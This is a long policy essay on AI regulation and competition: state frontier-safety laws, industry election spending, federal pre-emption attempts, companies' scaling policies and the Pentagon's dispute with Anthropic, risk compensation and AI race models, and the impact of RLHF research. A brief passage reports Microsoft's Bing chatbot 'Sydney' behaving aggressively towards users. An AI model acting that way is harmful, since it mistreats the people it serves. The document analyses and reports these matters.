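Companies have put far more visible effort into changing AI laws than into designing models around them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

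A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It kept the duty to plan for catastrophic risks and added public disclosure, but dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Opposition from companies probably helped weaken both laws, but it didn't stop them. Newsom's stated objection doesn't fully explain the change, because SB 53 is also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

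The industry then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a political spending group with money from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compares it to a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related non-profit, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

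Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost, but because his supporters in the AI world spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, his loss is poor evidence that industry money beat him. The spending could still have deterred other state legislators, who now know that proposing a safety bill might bring an $8 million campaign against them.

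But the attack on Bores also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman backed out of a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. One explanation is that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead said that primaries are a more effective place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their views on AI.

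In November, ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because many of those candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Some may not support the group's agenda. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress. Rutinel had made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

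Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so politicians may now fear voters more than the industry's money. But the industry can get much of what it wants by blocking bills, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed a broad pre-emption measure, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group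 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The order couldn't repeal any state law by itself, and New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

The administration has had more success discouraging new laws. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, though Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about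 the original law on the day he signed it.

Other states kept regulating AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In October, the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a larger one that also handles criminal misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The larger task force took over the earlier one's open matters.

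Proposals in Congress have gradually become less restrictive of the states. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the ban.

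The two representatives' July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. After the November elections, Trahan proposed a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to help build new models, covering that activity directly instead of relying on compute alone. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

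### Whether state laws provoked the federal response

The industry blames the states for the problem. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies can't easily serve the whole country if each state defines AI products differently. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. He sees pre-emption only as a means to a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

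CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on its assumptions about growth.

Defenders of state laws reply that states acted because Congress hadn't. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both make this argument. Butler also denies that the president has the power to cancel state laws. On this view, the administration and much of the industry wanted less regulation from the start, and the patchwork of state laws gave them a respectable reason to ask for it.

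For frontier safety laws, the dates fit this second account better. Trump had already made deregulation a priority in an order of January 2025, and the House passed its ten-year ban that May, before either SB 53 or the RAISE Act had become law. The December order opens with American leadership in AI, the same aim that officials had cited against regulation for years. The Utah case fits this account too. The White House called HB 286 unfixable, even though the bill would have added little to the confusion that Schruers describes, since it put its heaviest duties on a handful of very large developers and used thresholds that other states already had.

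Still, if states hadn't passed any AI laws, there would have been nothing to pre-empt. Colorado's 2024 law, which covered AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, raised fears about harm to innovation well before the federal campaign began, and SB 1047 had shown companies how much one large state might demand. State legislation as a whole probably made the campaign more urgent. But the frontier safety laws are a small part of that legislation, and I doubt the campaign would have been much weaker without them.

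A state deciding whether to pass another safety law should consider how much the law would raise the chance of pre-emption, however high that chance already is. Suppose the new law would prevent 10 units of harm, laws already in force elsewhere prevent 30, and pre-emption would cancel them all. If the new law raises the chance of pre-emption from zero to $x$, its expected net benefit is $10(1-x) - 30x$, which is negative when $x$ is above 25%. If the chance of pre-emption is 60% whether or not the state acts, the law can't backfire in this way, and its expected benefit is still 4 units.

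So far the federal response has offset only part of what the states have done. As of December 2026, SB 53 is still in force and Congress hasn't passed a law to override it. Utah's bill failed, and Colorado's law is now narrower, though the federal government was only partly responsible for that change. If the latest version of Trahan's bill became law, it would strengthen the states' work by extending similar duties nationwide. Democrats will control both houses from January, but with about 56 Senate seats they will need some Republican votes to pass it, as well as Trump's signature.

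Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. The White House may oppose it again, but this time he will be in the state Senate. He beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House came out against the bill.

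## When one AI company holds back alone

Unlike a safety law, one company's decision to restrain itself doesn't bind its rivals. Some people predict that rivals will sell to the customers it refuses and release the kind of model it withholds. Others predict that rivals will copy its restraint, because customers, employees and governments will come to expect the same standard from every company. Anthropic calls this second outcome a "race to the top".

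For the risky part of a company's work, the first prediction implies a negative reaction slope and the second a positive one. The slope could also be zero, in which case rivals carry on as before and the cautious company falls behind.

A positive slope is also risky, because rivals who match a company when it becomes more careful may match it when it becomes less careful too.

### The frameworks that followed Anthropic's

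In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. In a footnote, it added that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because other companies had dangerous models too. It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

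In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as unilateral but said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had such a policy by early 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), some rivals also copied its use of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's conversations for help with biological weapons.

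Anthropic can't take all the credit for this. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, which developed it in early 2023 and has since advised many companies on their policies. The British government was also promoting such policies that autumn. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies signed a commitment to write them. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, says that up to 20 had signed by the following February. But Painter added that companies' security experts mostly needed to know what other companies had commonly promised, which suggests that other companies' example did matter.

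California, New York and the EU later made large developers publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic says the earlier voluntary ones helped inform those laws. That is plausible, since legislators could require what the biggest companies were already doing.

A rival may publish the same kind of document without behaving the same way. Painter worried that companies would publish long evaluations that no outsider would read closely enough to check whether the tests supported the conclusions.

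### Clauses about what rivals do

METR's original proposal let a company continue if it believed that the risk from other developers was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. The company would have to tell the authorities how high the risk was and call for the state to intervene. Anthropic's first policy contained only the narrow emergency exception, which the company widened in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

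In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause of its own to its safety policy. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under the full policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

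OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release of a model without safeguards would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from the rival's model, refusing to help achieves little. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to get.

Clauses like this can also lower standards across the industry. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the first two relax to 4, each is still more careful than the third, but the average falls from 6 to about 3.7. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

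In February 2026, Anthropic went further and separated its own plans from a list of stricter measures that it thought the whole industry should take. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause, though it didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. Its main reason was that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

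Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. It also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security to be impossible at present. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

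An appendix to the new policy sets out how Anthropic will react to its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building an extremely capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors near that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
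- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These promises commit Anthropic to a positive slope, meaning it will be more careful when its rivals are. The second is hard to trigger because one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If every company made the same promise, all of them might be careful or none might, depending on what each could prove about the others. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide some of that proof.

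The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of abandoning many of its commitments. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though they preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. OpenAI does not seem to have followed Anthropic in weakening its commitments. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its existing framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in August it tightened its precautions.

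### Delaying a model

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it. It explained in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a chatbot boom. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when its model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use.

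Claude's absence from the market probably wasn't why OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the slope of OpenAI's response seems more likely to be zero than negative. Delaying Claude's release may have postponed the AI boom by some months, but it also let OpenAI become the best-known company in the field.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest recent example. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity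 it monitors.

There is no good evidence on how rivals responded to OpenAI's two-week pause. OpenAI announced the pause only after it had happened, so rivals had little chance to copy or exploit it. But the pause does show that a company will sometimes delay without waiting for its rivals, at least when an accident could happen inside its own systems. In that case, the company gets much of the benefit of its own caution. It gets far less from preventing a harm that people outside the company would suffer and that another company's model might cause anyway.

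### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". In a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) nonetheless describes an intimate relationship between the armed forces and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

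The Pentagon's position was that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a tool the military has bought. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes Anthropic's limits more broadly than Anthropic itself does. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that this threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million as well as business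 with other companies. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that same night. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also barred mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI copied part of Anthropic's position while taking the work. The main difference is that Anthropic wanted its limit on weapons to apply whatever the law allowed, whereas OpenAI tied its limit to existing law and policy. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard.

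Replacing Claude took months, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. By September about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This included all work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

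The size of the offset depends on what Anthropic was trying to achieve. It succeeded if it only wanted to stay out of surveillance and autonomous killing itself. If it wanted to keep AI out of those uses altogether, other companies could cancel the whole benefit, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. The offset would be larger still if the replacement were less reliable than Claude. No public evidence shows that the military has used the replacements for either purpose, so the actual size of the offset is unknown.

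The dispute also made future refusals less powerful. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and now wanted several, so if a company refuses in future, its replacements will already be installed.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon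 Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. Until it rules, the Pentagon can keep contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

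Anthropic had warned that the designation could cost it billions, but its other government business has grown. On 27 October it announced an agreement that gives federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount. Anthropic says use by civilian federal agencies has risen about 20-fold in a year (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). The White House had resumed talks with Anthropic in April, after the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity capabilities. The Cato Institute reports that some agencies had already decided to use Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. A company can refuse a customer more safely when it also offers something the customer can't easily buy elsewhere.

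### Founding a safer lab

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used a similar prediction about rivals to justify starting new labs rather than holding back. They reasoned that if others were going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be better for careful people to be at the front. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to emails that later emerged in a lawsuit. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who distrusted its direction left to found Anthropic.

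OpenAI and Anthropic both added to competition. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Founding a lab out of distrust has also been easy to copy. Musk founded xAI in 2023, partly because he distrusted OpenAI.

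The founders reply that the race would have happened without them, that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful company can influence the rest. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic argues that staying out would "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The spread of safety frameworks supports the claim about influence. But the founders profit from the conclusion, and nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved alone.

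Suppose the leading lab would build a dangerous system with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A more careful newcomer would run a 6% chance and is equally likely to build it first, so the average risk falls to 8%. If the extra competition makes both labs hurry and adds 2 points to each one's risk, the average returns to 10%, which fully offsets the benefit of the newcomer's entry. If the newcomer's example also persuades both labs to take precautions that cut each one's risk by 1 point, the average is 9%. Half the benefit is then lost, for an offset ratio of 0.5. The newcomer must also stay more careful than its rivals under commercial pressure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that OpenAI would do so.

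### Why rivals copy some restraint and replace the rest

| Kind of restraint | What rivals did | Main cost of copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Eleven companies did the same | Staff time |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Promised it in their frameworks | Staff time and compute |
| Screening for help with biological weapons | Some did the same | Compute and some frustrated customers |
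| Delaying a model | No clear case of copying | Months of sales and perhaps a lead |
| Refusing some military uses | OpenAI and xAI took the work, OpenAI with softer limits | A large customer |

Rivals copied the cheaper kinds of restraint but few of the expensive ones. One reason is that a company's restraint can change how much it costs rivals to copy it. Suppose two labs each earn $50 million from a customer that splits its business between them. If one refuses the business, the other can earn the full $100 million, so refusing too would cost it twice as much as before. A published framework instead encourages copying, because rivals can adapt its text and a company without one looks careless. Economists call the first kind of restraint a strategic substitute and the second a strategic complement.

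Only a few cases show this pattern, and cost isn't the only explanation for it. Governments asked for frameworks and tests, while the US government punished the company that refused the military. Restraint that costs companies little may also spread partly because it changes little. The classifiers are the most encouraging case, since they cost money to run and directly block a dangerous use.

Safety policies can also become easier to follow. Painter said a company with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop its research and move its whole team to security to meet the stricter standards. He thought such policies would be more likely to succeed if meeting the standards took dramatically less work. A large lab that wants small ones to copy its security could therefore give them tools that a few engineers can install.

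## Safety techniques that make faster development possible

Cheaper safety tools make it easier for small labs to be cautious, but they can also make risky work more attractive. A company that was holding back a dangerous model may release it once a new technique makes it safer, or start on the next model sooner. Researchers who study road accidents call this response risk compensation.

Suppose the total risk from AI is the hazard of each step, such as a training run or a release, multiplied by the number of steps. A new technique halves the hazard. If developers respond by taking 1.5 times as many steps, total risk falls to 75% of its original level (0.5 × 1.5). The technique alone would have cut risk by 50 percentage points, and the extra steps add back 25, so the offset ratio is 25/50, or 0.5. If developers take 2.5 times as many steps, total risk rises to 125% of its original level and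 the offset ratio is 1.5.

Small safety improvements are the easiest to cancel. If a technique removes 10% of the hazard from each development step, it does net harm once developers take 12% more steps. A technique that halves the hazard backfires only if the number of steps more than doubles, and one that removes 90% backfires only if the number rises more than tenfold.

### What drivers do with safer cars

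In the 1960s the US government required cars to have safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that these rules had not reduced total road deaths. He found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, as the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) recounts. He argued that safety devices make what he called driving intensity, such as speed, less dangerous for drivers, so they choose more of it.

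Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how much more risk drivers will take, according to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006). The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that drivers always return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. On his theory, the extra risk they take cancels practically all of the safety gain unless something changes that level.

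Later studies mostly found a much smaller offset than Peltzman had. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. He also found that regulated cars killed somewhat fewer pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the devices' benefits seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

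The size of the offset also depends on the safety measure. Evans (1991) reviewed dozens of studies in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* and compared the safety gain engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour with the gain that followed. His results convert easily into offset ratios.

| Change | What happened | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Deaths fell about as much as engineers expected | −0.2 to 0.1 |
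| Faster acceleration | Drivers pulled out into shorter gaps, using up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin | 0.74 |
| Antilock brakes in Munich taxis | As many crashes as before, but less serious ones | Probably below 1 |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing | Above 1 |

Drivers can use better brakes and acceleration to go faster, whereas seat belts only protect people in a crash. If AI developers behave similarly, they should cancel less of the safety benefit from a tool for shutting down a misbehaving model than from a technique that also makes the model more useful. The painted crossings probably failed for a different reason, by making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. A company that overestimates a safety technique could likewise feel safer than it is.

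Drivers, however, are seldom trying to reach their destination before a rival. Competition could make AI developers respond more strongly than drivers do.

### Teams that give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

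A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the model's formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
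| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If both teams are completely safe and one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it now has a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

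A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety. With a capability of 0.5, it sets its safety at only 0.25. When both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety on the size of its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.3, just low enough that the runner-up couldn't win even by abandoning all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

Publishing capability test results could therefore raise the risk, although it sounds like a safety measure. It can also lower the risk. If $e$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they also know each other's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but companies that test their models do know them.

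The highest score always wins in this model, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a lead only raises the chance of victory. When capabilities are published, rivals who discover that they are close cut safety drastically, while those who discover that they are far apart compete less. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead is nearly decisive.

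Armstrong and his co-authors didn't include a safety technique, but it is easy to add one. Let $h$ be the chance that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster, so that the chance with precautions is $h(1-s)$. The original model has $h=1$, and a new technique lowers it. When teams don't know any capabilities, they stop cutting safety at the point where

$$\frac{e\,[1-h(1-s)]}{\mu} = \frac{h}{n}$$

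Here $n$ is the number of teams. The left side is what a team gains from a slightly better chance of winning, and the right side is the extra danger if it would have won anyway. A smaller $h$ makes cutting corners less dangerous, so teams cut more of them. With two teams and $e=\mu=1$, the results are:

| Chance of disaster without precautions | Safety level the teams choose | Actual chance of disaster |
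|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 40% | 0 | 40% |

A technique that removes a fifth of the hazard raises the risk from 50% to 60%, because the teams respond to the better technology by giving up some of their own precautions. The technique has to remove more than half of the hazard before the race is safer than it was without it. Once the teams have no precautions left to give up, any further improvement in the technique lowers the risk. A developer may similarly cut its safety work when a weak law makes its customers do the rest.

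### When a safer weapon raises the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result for states racing to deploy a risky military technology. In its model, a state's knowledge has three levels, and in every period the state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but also the greatest risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win safely.

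In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the less powerful version has a 5% chance of disaster, and one state starts at level 2 while the other is at level 1. Stafford and colleagues find that the states change their behaviour when the risk of the most powerful version is about 17% and again at about 20%. Calculating the total chance of disaster from the same numbers gives this table:

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
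|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the less powerful version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less powerful version, the laggard waits, and both use the most powerful if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 8% | Both always use the most powerful version | 9% |

Lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would raise the total chance of disaster from 4% to 17%. The improvement would have no direct benefit, because neither state was using that version before mastering the technology. Even a reduction to 8% would leave the total chance of disaster above 4%.

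This reversal happens only if states are holding back from the riskiest version because it is so dangerous. If they already use it at every stage, making it safer helps. Bitter enemies are less willing to hold back, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between milder rivals. Even so, greater enmity never lowers the total risk in the model and often raises it.

Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share small improvements until they add up to a large one. Another option is to make the less powerful version safer, so that states prefer it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a related model to show that a leader can sometimes share technical knowledge in exchange for a laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader could offer a safety insight on these terms.

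The numbers depend on the example, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds similar patterns with more than two racers and when an accident harms only the state that caused it. The race in the paper ends with a single successful deployment, which is an important difference from AI companies, since they release one model after another and can learn from small failures.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. People compare a model's answers, and engineers use those judgements to train the model to give answers people prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, thought researchers needed a basic way to make AI do what people want before they could tackle harder problems, such as supervising a model whose answers people can't easily check. His colleague Geoffrey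 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over that team, and some of its members began applying the method to commercial models.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google had declared a "code red". If RLHF turned an awkward text predictor into a chatbot that companies could sell, then safety researchers helped start the race they feared.

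Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic in the comments guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI only 1 to 4 weeks closer, and that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it a few days closer.

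Once Christiano understood that the critic meant $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, he said he would probably accept the figure. His main disagreement was about the method's importance. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, a release that made it much easier for people to try, and improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed. He thought OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model to imitate good conversations.

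In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving aggressively towards users. The critic relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the result showed imitation wasn't good enough for a commercial product. But the episode is weak evidence about what a competent company could have achieved by imitation, because Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which some older models trained without RLHF did not do.

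### What would have happened without RLHF

Christiano argued that someone else would soon have developed RLHF. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who wanted to make useful products, led the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if colleagues had warned him about its commercial effects. The critic also thought that if RLHF was inevitable, a lab without ties to the same group should have built a comparable system, but none had.

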